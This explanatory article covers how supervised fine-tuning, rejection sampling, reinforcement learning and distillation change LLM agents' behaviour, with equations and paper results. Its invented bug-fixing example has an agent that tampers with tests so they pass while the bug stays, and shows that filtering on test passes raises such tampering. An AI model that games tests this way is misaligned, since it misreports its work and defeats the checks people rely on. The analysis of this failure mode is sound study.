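# How post-training methods reshape what AI agents do: supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

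## Agent trajectories and what training can change in them

A large language model first learns to predict text by estimating how probable each possible continuation is. In post-training, developers further adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it follows instructions, solves problems or operates software. Much post-training is now aimed at agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a terminal, a search engine or a code editor. An agent works through a task by calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

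Developers mostly use four kinds of post-training for agents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce demonstrations by people or by a stronger model. In rejection sampling, a model attempts each task several times, and the developer trains it only on the attempts that pass a check. Reinforcement learning (RL) also starts from the model's own attempts, but uses a numerical reward to make good ones more likely and bad ones less likely. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) scores every word that the model in training (the student) wrote in its own attempts. All four methods can be compared by how they change the probability that the model gives to every complete way a task could go.

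### Tokens, turns and histories

A coding agent that has received a bug report writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A series of tokens makes up an action, which consists of some reasoning followed by a command, such as one that opens a file. The computer executes the command and returns a reply, which might be the file's contents, an error message or a list of failed tests. An action and the reply to it form a turn. The environment (everything outside the model that responds to it) reacts only to complete actions. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this kind on real software issues and allowed up to 100 turns per attempt.

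The history is everything the model has seen when it chooses an action: the task, its own earlier actions and all the replies. Li and colleagues call this the "state", the usual term in reinforcement learning, but the history is not quite the same as the true state of the environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the agent's task as partially observed, meaning that each reply describes only part of the true state. For example, a terminal prints the failing test but not the rest of the file system, and the agent has to act on what it has read.

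A policy, such as a language model, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history. A trajectory is one complete attempt, including the prompt and all actions and replies. A verifier is a program or model that judges the trajectory, for instance by running the project's tests.

In practice, a trajectory is a single long text that combines the model's output with text from its environment. *Search-R1* (2025), for example, trained models to use a search engine. The model writes a query between two marker tags. When the closing tag appears, the training system stops the model, runs the search, inserts the results between another pair of tags, and lets the model continue. The cycle ends when the model gives an answer or runs out of permitted actions.

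### The probability of a trajectory

Write $x$ for the task, $a_t$ for the action in turn $t$, $o_t$ for the reply, and $h_t$ for the history before the action. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is a product over them:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_i \pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i})$$

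where $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the action and $a_{t,<i}$ the tokens before it. The probability of the whole trajectory $\tau$ then multiplies three kinds of factor:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = q(x) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the chance of receiving this task and $P_{\text{env}}$ the chance of each reply. As Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, state explicitly, neither the tasks nor the environment's behaviour depends on $\theta$. Only the policy factors do. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient (the direction in which a small change of weights raises a quantity fastest) removes every term without $\theta$ in it:

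$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Each term on the right is itself a sum over the action's tokens. Computing the gradient by turn or by token therefore gives the same result, so a developer can reason about whole turns while the software works token by token.

So training can make a model write a wrong patch less often, but it cannot make that patch pass a sound test suite. Training also indirectly changes the situations the model faces later, because each action becomes part of the history that the model acts on next. For this reason, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often a model reaches a given history from how probable the useful actions are once it gets there.

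### A bug to fix

A small invented example shows the difference. An agent must fix a bug in two moves. It first either reads the relevant file or edits the code without reading it, and then it submits a final change. For simplicity, we assume that tool outputs are deterministic, so every environment factor equals 1.

The base model, meaning the model before the training step under discussion, reads first with probability 0.4 and edits blind with probability 0.6. After reading, it fixes the bug half of the time and fails half of the time. After a blind edit it fixes the bug with probability 1/6 and fails with probability 2/3. In the remaining 1/6 of cases it tampers with the test so that the test passes and the bug stays. The teacher reads first with probability 0.95, and then fixes the bug 0.9 of the time. If it does edit blind, it goes on to fix the bug with probability 0.7, tampers with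 0.02 and fails with 0.28. Multiplying along each path gives five trajectories:

| Trajectory | Tests | Base model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, then fixes the bug | pass | 0.20 | 0.855 |
| Reads, then fails | fail | 0.20 | 0.095 |
| Edits blind, then fixes the bug | pass | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Edits blind, then tampers with the test | pass | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Edits blind, then fails | fail | 0.40 | 0.014 |

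The base model passes the tests in 40% of its trajectories, but a quarter of those passes involve tampering, so its true repair rate is 30%. The teacher passes in 89.1% of its trajectories, and nearly all of those passes are real repairs.

If training changes only the first choice, raising the base model's probability of reading from 0.4 to 0.95, tampering falls from 10% of trajectories to 0.8% and the repair rate climbs to 48%. The model tampers less because it makes fewer blind edits. Its probability of tampering after a blind edit is still 1/6, so anything that leads it into one, such as a file it cannot open, would bring the old behaviour back.

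### Why the loss leaves out tool replies

Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for a language model normally adds up a contribution from every token in the text. In an agent's trajectory, many of those tokens come from tools. Without a correction, RL would treat a line of an error message as the model's own output and raise or lower its probability according to how the attempt turned out. The gradient formula above has no terms for tool tokens, so developers apply a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps the model's own tokens in the loss and drops the tools' replies.

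The model still reads the replies, since it could hardly choose its next command without them. *Search-R1* also leaves them out of the penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, excludes them from the ratio of new to old token probabilities that many RL methods compute. It argues that without the mask, a model rewarded for predicting returned rows would learn the contents of particular databases, when the aim is to teach it how to inspect one.

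Experiments mostly support this. In *Search-R1*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by RL scored higher with the mask than without it on all seven question-answering sets. With the mask, 48.0% of its answers on Natural Questions were exactly right, compared with 38.8% without it. On HotpotQA the figures were 43.3% and 32.5%. Removing the mask did more damage in *Tool-Star* (2025), where a 3-billion-parameter model used search and a Python interpreter together and the reward soon collapsed to its floor of −1. This had not happened in earlier work with a single tool, and *Tool-Star* speculates that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

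A model can also be trained to predict replies on purpose, as opposed to receiving the reward signal on them by mistake. The environment's probabilities remain fixed, but the model's own prediction of what a command will print depends on $\theta$. SFT masks replies by convention, and the mathematics doesn't require it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, compared SFT with and without masking on 50,000 terminal trajectories in which replies made up about 45% of the tokens. The masked and unmasked models performed similarly directly after SFT but differed after the same course of RL. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% at the first attempt if SFT had included the replies and 5.6% if it had not. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on replies solved fewer tasks at the first attempt (11.0% against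 12.3%) but more when it had sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%).

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate loss to RL for predicting terminal output, with a small weight of 0.05. First-attempt success on the same benchmark rose from 2.70% to 5.17% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The gain was slight for a model that had already gone through SFT on expert demonstrations, from 7.64% to 7.87%. At a weight of 0.2, some runs degenerated into commands whose output was predictable but useless. Zhang and colleagues later tried the same extra loss after ordinary masked SFT, which lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score from 12.3% to 9.6%.

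It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from knowing the environment better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, rewarded a model for predicting the next reply in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. First-attempt success rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. When they repeated the training with real replies taken from the wrong moments, so that the model learned false consequences, success still reached 34.6%. A reward decided by coin flip gave 30.4%. Their method scores written predictions and does not put a loss on the reply tokens, so the result does not carry over directly to *ECHO*. Still, a better score after such training is weak evidence that the agent has learned how its environment works. The methods compared from here on keep the mask.

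### Forward and reverse KL

Several of these methods pull the model towards a target distribution, the distribution over trajectories that the method would produce if it reached its optimum exactly. The usual measure of the remaining gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It has two directions. With $p$ for the target and $\pi$ for the model,

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

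Suppose the only choice is between reading and editing. The target does each half of the time, and the model reads 99 times in 100. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

and the reverse KL is

$$0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

If the model stopped editing entirely, the forward KL would become infinite, while the reverse KL would rise only to 0.69. Forward KL penalizes a model for missing something the target does. If the target instead reads 99 times in 100 and the model splits evenly, the two values swap, to 0.64 for forward KL and 1.61 for reverse KL, because reverse KL penalizes a model for doing what the target rarely does.

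The forward and reverse KL are both zero only when model and target agree completely, so a model that could match its target exactly would learn the same behaviour by minimising either. The choice matters because real models fall short of their targets and training stops early. It also determines where the data must come from. The forward KL averages over the target's behaviour, so it needs samples from the target. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that maximising the probability of a fixed set of texts, as pretraining does, amounts to minimising the forward KL. SFT applies the same objective to demonstrations. The reverse KL averages over the model's own behaviour, and on-policy distillation in the version of Li and colleagues minimises it at the histories the student reaches.

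For whole trajectories, the environment's factors cancel out of the ratio, leaving a sum of the gaps at each turn, weighted by how often each history occurs. In the bug-fixing example, the forward KL between teacher and base model is about 1.08. The base model's behavior after a blind edit contributes only 0.04 of that, because the teacher edits blind 5% of the time. The reverse KL is about 1.76, and the same behavior contributes 0.42 of it, because the base model edits blind 60% of the time. The two contributions differ almost entirely because of how often each model edits blind, since the gap after a blind edit is nearly equal in the two directions (0.72 forward and 0.69 reverse).

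### On-policy and off-policy data

Training is on-policy when the trajectories come from the current model and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. Zhao and colleagues make this their main division among post-training methods. They separate it from the older distinction between offline learning, where the data are a fixed collection, and online learning, where data keep arriving. Rejection sampling can be off-policy or on-policy. Wang and colleagues describe a basic version that samples once from a fixed starting model and an online version that samples again from the model as it changes.

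Each source has a drawback. If the base model in the example trained on 1,000 of the teacher's trajectories, only about 50 would contain a blind edit. The model itself makes a blind edit in six attempts out of ten, so it would get very little practice at the situation it meets most often. If it trained on 1,000 of its own trajectories, 600 would contain a blind edit, but in only 200 would it read the file and then get the fix right. Its own trajectories would also never include a useful action that it never takes, however many were collected.

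Even an on-policy trajectory contains text the model didn't generate, because it includes replies from tools. *VerlTool* (2025), a software framework for training agents with tools, describes the tokens in these replies as off-policy with respect to the model and gives this as a reason for masking them.

### One update, three choices

Li and colleagues write SFT, RL and on-policy distillation as versions of a single update. Draw a history $h$ from some source. Draw an action $a$ for that history, again from some source. Then move the weights along the gradient of the action's log-probability, multiplied by a number $w$:

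$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{h,\,a}\big[\,w(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\big]$$

The histories, actions and weights count as fixed data during the step. A positive $w$ makes the action more probable after that history, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero leaves it out. Many methods add a term that holds the model near a reference version of itself, often a reverse KL. The methods differ in the three choices:

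| Method | Histories from | Actions from | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | the demonstrator | the demonstrator | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | sampled attempts | the same attempts | 1 if the verifier accepts, otherwise 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | the current model | the current model | the advantage: how much better the action turned out than the model's average from that history |
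| On-policy distillation | the current model | the current model | log-probability under the teacher minus log-probability under the student |

Suppose a single adjustable number, the log-odds of reading, controls the first decision in the example. At the base model's probability of 0.4, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.6 for reading and −0.4 for editing. If the actions come from the teacher and every weight is 1, the average push is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is the distance between the teacher's 0.95 and the model's 0.4. If the actions come from the model itself, with the same weights, the average push is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. A model that copies itself without selection therefore changes only by random drift. Demonstrations carry information in the choice of actions, whereas on-policy methods must put all of it into the weight. Weighting the model's own attempts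 by whether the tests pass gives a small push towards reading, 0.04, because half of the attempts that begin with reading pass, compared with a third of those that begin with editing.

The same sum shows why RL can subtract an average from its rewards. Adding any constant to all the weights at a given history doesn't change the expected update, so RL can use whichever constant makes the estimates least noisy.

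The three choices can be made separately, and some methods combine them in other ways. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, argues that people discussing training too often focus on the signal and neglect where the histories came from. Li and colleagues propose a mixture in which teacher and student take turns at random during a trajectory, and the student then learns, with weight 1, the action the teacher would have taken at every history in it. This method needs only the teacher's actions, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, which Li and colleagues point out are unavailable for closed models such as GPT and Gemini.

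## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrated trajectories

Robotics researchers know SFT as behaviour cloning, and much of the theory about it comes from their work on driving and video games.

### The demonstrator's distribution as target

Write $\mu$ for the demonstrator's policy and $p_\mu$ for the distribution over trajectories that it produces. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to a demonstration, and it splits into two parts:

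$$-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\mu}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_\mu \,\|\, p_\theta) + H(p_\mu)$$

The entropy $H(p_\mu)$ measures how varied the demonstrator is and doesn't depend on the model's weights. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount. Written out as a sum over turns, the forward KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\mu \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\mu}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

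Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the demonstrator's whole distribution, including its failures. At the optimum, the model in the bug-fixing example would repair the bug in 89% of attempts, tamper with the test in 0.1% and fail in 10.9%, the same rates as the teacher. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn the failures has to filter them out with tests before training.

Training data often contains only one demonstration per task. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TMS* that the target for that task then puts all its probability on a single text, so the loss does not reward other correct answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the MATH problem set for 5,000 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the loss on the training solutions fell from 0.42 to 0.04. The model got worse at predicting the reference solutions to held-out problems, where the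 loss rose from 0.44 to 0.98, but its accuracy still rose from 56.5% to 62.4%.

The loss also weights every demonstrated token equally, whether or not it affected the outcome. Suppose the command that opens the file takes 10 tokens and the patch takes 290. The command then contributes one thirtieth of the terms in the loss, although reading the file first triples the base model's chance of a real repair, from 1/6 to 1/2.

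Some demonstrated tokens contribute very little to training. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut the middle out of long solutions to maths and science problems and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the beginnings and ends. The model averaged 75.2%, compared with 73.5% when trained on the full solutions and 71.8% when trained on the ends alone. These were reasoning tasks without tools. An agent's middle turns are harder to cut because later commands depend on the replies the agent received in them, though a developer could keep those turns in the history and exclude them from the loss.

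### Too little practice where the student fails

In the bug-fixing example, a blind edit begins only 5% of the teacher's demonstrations but 60% of the student's own attempts before training. How much this mismatch lowers the repair rate depends on how well the student learns to copy the teacher's first choice. Suppose that when training stops, the student reads first in 70% of attempts and fixes the bug in 90% of those, but after a blind edit it still succeeds only 1/6 of the time, like the base model. Its repair rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 68%. If it matched the teacher's 70% success rate after a blind edit, its repair rate would be 84%. A student that copied the first choice perfectly would make blind edits in only 5% of attempts, so the same weakness after them would lower its repair rate by less than 3 points.

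In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that smaller models often respond to a failed tool call by repeating it. They argue that a fixed collection of error cases doesn't match the errors a model actually makes, so their method builds practice cases from the model's own failures during RL. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a multi-turn tool-calling benchmark from 42.75% to 46.75%.

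### How errors compound

A mistake on one turn alters the history for every later turn, and may lead the agent into situations that no demonstration covers. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound the resulting loss. Let a task last $T$ turns, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the agent departs from the expert's action, measured at histories the expert reaches. The chance of departing at least once is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a departure can add at most $T$ to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that on some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of $T$.

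With 50 turns and a 1% error rate, the bound allows up to 25 spoiled turns. An agent that never recovers from its first error spoils 10.9 turns on average, and one that recovers immediately spoils 0.5. Over 100 turns, the agent that never recovers spoils 37.2 on average, more than three times as many as over 50.

Most tool-using agents are scored once, at the end of the task, so they can lose at most one unit of reward and the bound shrinks to $T\varepsilon$, or 0.5 here. The agent that errs on 1% of turns and never recovers completes 50 turns without an error with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%. For 100 turns, the probability falls to 36.6%.

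Current models sometimes recover from their errors, so the assumption that they never do is too pessimistic. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong action into trajectories and let a 4-billion-parameter model continue. Even before RL, the model still succeeded in 38.6% of cases in FrozenLake, a grid game, and 22.9% in multi-turn programming. If the agent in the 50-turn example recovered from 30% of its errors, its chance of finishing without an unrecovered error would rise from 60.5% to 70.4%.

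The theoretical bounds also depend on whether the agent can recover from a slip. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ describes errors at histories the learner itself reaches and a single slip adds at most $u$ to the cost the expert would incur from there on. Their algorithm, DAgger, achieves this by having the expert label the learner's own histories. The advantage disappears when slips are irreversible, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, algorithms that can query the expert do no better than behaviour cloning.

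Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the idea that behaviour cloning must get worse as tasks get longer. The older analysis takes the error rate per turn as given. They ask instead how small the error becomes after training on $n$ complete trajectories with the log-probability loss that SFT uses. For a deterministic expert and a total reward of at most $R$, the shortfall is of order

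$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent. The number of turns doesn't appear. Longer demonstrations contain more evidence about the expert, so the error per turn can fall as the number of turns grows. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to the expert didn't grow with the length of the task.

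The result needs one set of weights for all turns, which a language model has. It also assumes that the student can represent the expert's policy, and a small model copying a large one often can't. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error then depends on length again. Even if some setting of the student's weights would come close to the teacher, next-token training can settle on a worse one, and the gap can grow in proportion to length. They prove that no loss that sums separate terms for each token or turn can avoid this in general. For agents, compounding error is therefore a serious risk mainly when the student is much weaker than its teacher or when mistakes are hard to undo.

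### Fine-tuning as a policy gradient

SFT averages over the demonstrator's actions, whereas on-policy RL averages over the model's own. Multiplying and dividing by the model's probability turns one into the other:

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\frac{\mu(a\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient, the update used in RL, weighted by the ratio $\mu/\pi_\theta$. The same rewriting works for whole trajectories. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to combine demonstrations and rewards in a single advantage. The rewriting requires the model to give every demonstrated action nonzero probability, which language models do.

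In the example, dividing the teacher's column by the base model's gives a weight of 4.28 for reading and then fixing the bug, 0.48 for reading and then failing, 0.35 for fixing it after a blind edit, 0.035 for failing after a blind edit, and 0.01 for tampering. The weights average 1 under the base model, and subtracting 1 from each leaves the expected update unchanged. After the subtraction, only reading and then fixing the bug has a positive weight. SFT here rewards resemblance to the teacher, so reading and then failing gets a higher weight than a blind edit that fixes the bug.

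Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the special case of a single reference answer, where the weight is $1/\pi_\theta$ for the reference and zero for everything else. A demonstrated token has a weight of 100 if the model gives it a probability of 1%, but only about 1.1 if the probability is 90%. They blame the large weights for unstable training and poor generalisation.

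The weight of 100 overstates the effect on the actual update. On its own, the model would sample the rare token only once in a hundred tries, which cancels the weight and leaves the ordinary SFT gradient. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gradient pushes up the demonstrated token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) by $1-\pi_\theta$. That is 0.99 for the rare token and 0.10 for the common one, so the rare token gets about ten times the push.

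On-policy RL with a reward of 1 for the reference token tends to do the opposite, because the model must sample the token before it can be rewarded. The expected push is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, for the rare token and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the common one. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes more generally that on-policy updates concentrate on sequences that are already likely.

SFT strongly reinforces demonstrated tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so it can teach an agent a command that it would almost never try. It reinforces a teacher's unusual phrasing and mistakes just as strongly. The developer can't tell from a token's low probability whether it belongs to a useful command, an unusual phrasing or a mistake.

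### Reweighting tokens

Wu and colleagues propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The size of the gradient on the token's logit becomes $\pi_\theta(1-\pi_\theta)$, or 0.01 for the rare token and 0.09 for the common one. This matches on-policy RL, although the histories still come from the demonstrator.

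Training on 100,000 maths problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's average score on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. Llama-3.2-3B gained much less from DFT, rising from 1.2% to 4.7%, compared with 3.2% with SFT.

DFT has also helped tool-using agents. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) tested it on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent uses a shop's tools while talking to a simulated customer. A 9-billion-parameter model completed 21.7% of tasks after SFT and 33.0% after DFT.

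The drawback is that the weights reinforce themselves. A token that starts out unlikely gets a small weight, so it stays unlikely and keeps that small weight. *PriFT* (2026) tracks one training example through a DFT run in which many likely tokens quickly approached a probability of 1 while many unlikely ones stayed near 0. If an unlikely token is the name of a tool the model has never used, DFT will be slow to teach that name. *GFT* (2026) applies the multiplier only to tokens below a chosen probability and leaves the rest at full weight, so unlikely tokens still get small weights.

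Other schemes are meant to distinguish useful surprises from noise. EAFT, one of the methods that Li, He and colleagues review, also takes into account how uncertain the model is. It reduces a token's weight mainly when the model confidently prefers another token, and less when the model has no clear preference. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes reducing a token's weight if the model would be unlikely to produce the rest of the demonstration after that token.

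All these schemes can weaken or strengthen the push towards a demonstrated token, but they can't reverse it. Li, He and colleagues therefore let SFT finish and freeze the changes it made to the weights. They then train small gates that shrink, amplify or reverse those changes as the model processes each token. On three models, their method, SCALE, beat DFT by an average of 1.9 to 6.1 points across maths benchmarks. They train the gates only to make the model's predictions more certain, and their two-answer analysis shows that this helps only if the model already leans towards the right answer. They didn't test SCALE on agents.

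### Bringing the demonstrations closer to the model

A developer can also change the data instead of the loss. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) have the base model rewrite each demonstration while seeing the expert's solution. Their procedure repeatedly cuts the draft at a random point, generates a new continuation with the model, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that favours text to which the model would assign high probability without seeing the solution. In theory, the distribution of the rewrites approaches the base model's own distribution restricted to answers equivalent to the expert's.

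On chemistry questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% after ordinary SFT and 66.0% after SFT on the resampled solutions. SFT on a single plain rewrite of the solutions gave 61.3%, so the repeated resampling mattered. The gain was far larger on hard maths problems, where ordinary SFT lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 31.5% to 24.3% and the resampled data raised it to 49.5%. On medical questions the gain was only one point, from 44.8% to 45.8%. The rewritten data suit only the model that produced them. A Qwen model trained on solutions resampled for an Olmo model did worse than every baseline.

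Karan and colleagues report no tests on agents. Changing a command in the middle of a trajectory can change every tool reply after it, so a developer would have to rerun the tools. Resampling only the reasoning would avoid the reruns but keep the teacher's choice of actions.

Khan and colleagues run SFT once, save ten checkpoints along the way and have each one answer every training prompt, with no verifier checking the answers. They then train a fresh copy of the base model on a mixture of three quarters checkpoint answers and one quarter original demonstrations.

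This hardly changed the score on the trained task, with 62.8% on MATH against 62.4% for SFT. But when Khan and colleagues allowed 100 attempts per problem, their model solved 74.0% and the SFT model 66.0%, so the mixture had preserved more ways of reaching an answer. It also reduced forgetting. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.9% before training, 65.4% after the mixture and 42.3% after SFT. These experiments didn't include tool use either.

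### Contrasting the expert's action with the model's own

SFT shows the model what the expert did, but it never singles out the mistake the model would have made instead. Chen and Yuille add that comparison with Agentic-DPO, an adaptation of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. At each history in an expert trajectory, the current student proposes four next actions. The method discards any that are invalid or equivalent to the expert's, and keeps the one the student finds most likely. The tools never execute it. With $a^+$ for the expert's action and $a^-$ for the student's, the loss is

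$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after an initial round of SFT. The loss falls as the model's preference for the expert's action over its own grows relative to the frozen copy's preference, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between the two preferences. In the bug-fixing example, a typical pair at the first turn would be reading the file (the expert's action) and editing it without reading it (the model's).

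The method also keeps an ordinary SFT term in the loss and shows the model each decision in several formats, for instance with renamed tools. GRPO is a common form of RL that compares several attempts at the same task. The percentages of τ-bench retail tasks completed were as follows.

| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
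| SFT with varied formats | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the difference in results between Agentic-DPO and GRPO is within the variation between runs. However, an Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because GRPO has to generate complete new attempts.

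The source of the improvement depends on the benchmark. On τ-bench, varied formats alone added only 2.1 points to the 9-billion-parameter model's SFT score, and the contrast added another 17.6. On StableToolBench, which tests tool calling, varied formats alone raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the full method reached 90.9%. Without the initial SFT, the model's output there drifted away from valid tool calls and accuracy fell to zero.

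Agentic-DPO still trains the model only on histories taken from expert trajectories. Some of these histories are rewritten to include an earlier mistake and its correction, but the developer inserts those mistakes. In the bug-fixing example, the method would directly train the first choice and make blind edits rarer, but only one demonstration in twenty would train the model on what to do after a blind edit. Chen and Yuille expect online interaction with the environment to remain useful for tasks that require exploration far beyond the expert's data.

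## Rejection sampling: imitating only the trajectories that pass

SFT trains a model to copy a demonstrator's failures along with its successes. In rejection sampling, the developer runs a verifier on several attempts at each task and applies the ordinary SFT loss only to those that pass. The attempts no longer have to come from an expert, and the model being trained can generate them.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the name "rejection sampling" to computational statistics, where it means imitating a distribution that is hard to sample directly by drawing from an easier one and discarding the draws that fail a test. Lambert reports that successful versions use 10 to 30 or more attempts per prompt. Early examples mostly concerned single answers. STaR (2022) trained a model on its own written reasoning when it led to a correct answer, and RAFT (2023)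 chose among answers using a reward model, which is trained to score text.

Developers now apply the same procedure to long agent trajectories. *Marathoner* (2026) had a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). *Marathoner* kept only the trajectories that passed every unit test, which left 40,820 for fine-tuning. If each harness ran each task once, about a quarter of the attempts passed.

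### The filtered target

Write $p_0$ for the sampling model's distribution over trajectories, and let $v(\tau)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts a trajectory and 0 if it doesn't. The filtered target is

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\,v(\tau)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau p_0(\tau)\,v(\tau)$$

where $Z$ is the model's pass rate. Rejected trajectories drop to zero, and accepted ones keep their relative probabilities. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that of all distributions that always pass, this one is the closest to the original model. For any distribution $q$ that contains only accepted trajectories,

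$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) + \log\tfrac{1}{Z}$$

and the first term on the right vanishes only when $q$ equals $p^*$.

The fine-tuning step minimises the forward KL to this target. Expanding the KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p^*}\big[\log p^*(\tau)\big] - \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_0}\big[v(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the weights being trained. The second is the SFT loss on the kept trajectories, up to the constant $1/Z$.

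In the bug-fixing example, the base model passes the tests 40% of the time. Dividing the probabilities of its three passing trajectories by 0.4 gives a target distribution of 50% reading and fixing, 25% fixing after a blind edit, and 25% tampering. The real repair rate would rise from 30% to 75%, but tampering would also rise, from 10% to 25%, because it passes the tests too. After a blind edit, the model would tamper half the time, up from a sixth.

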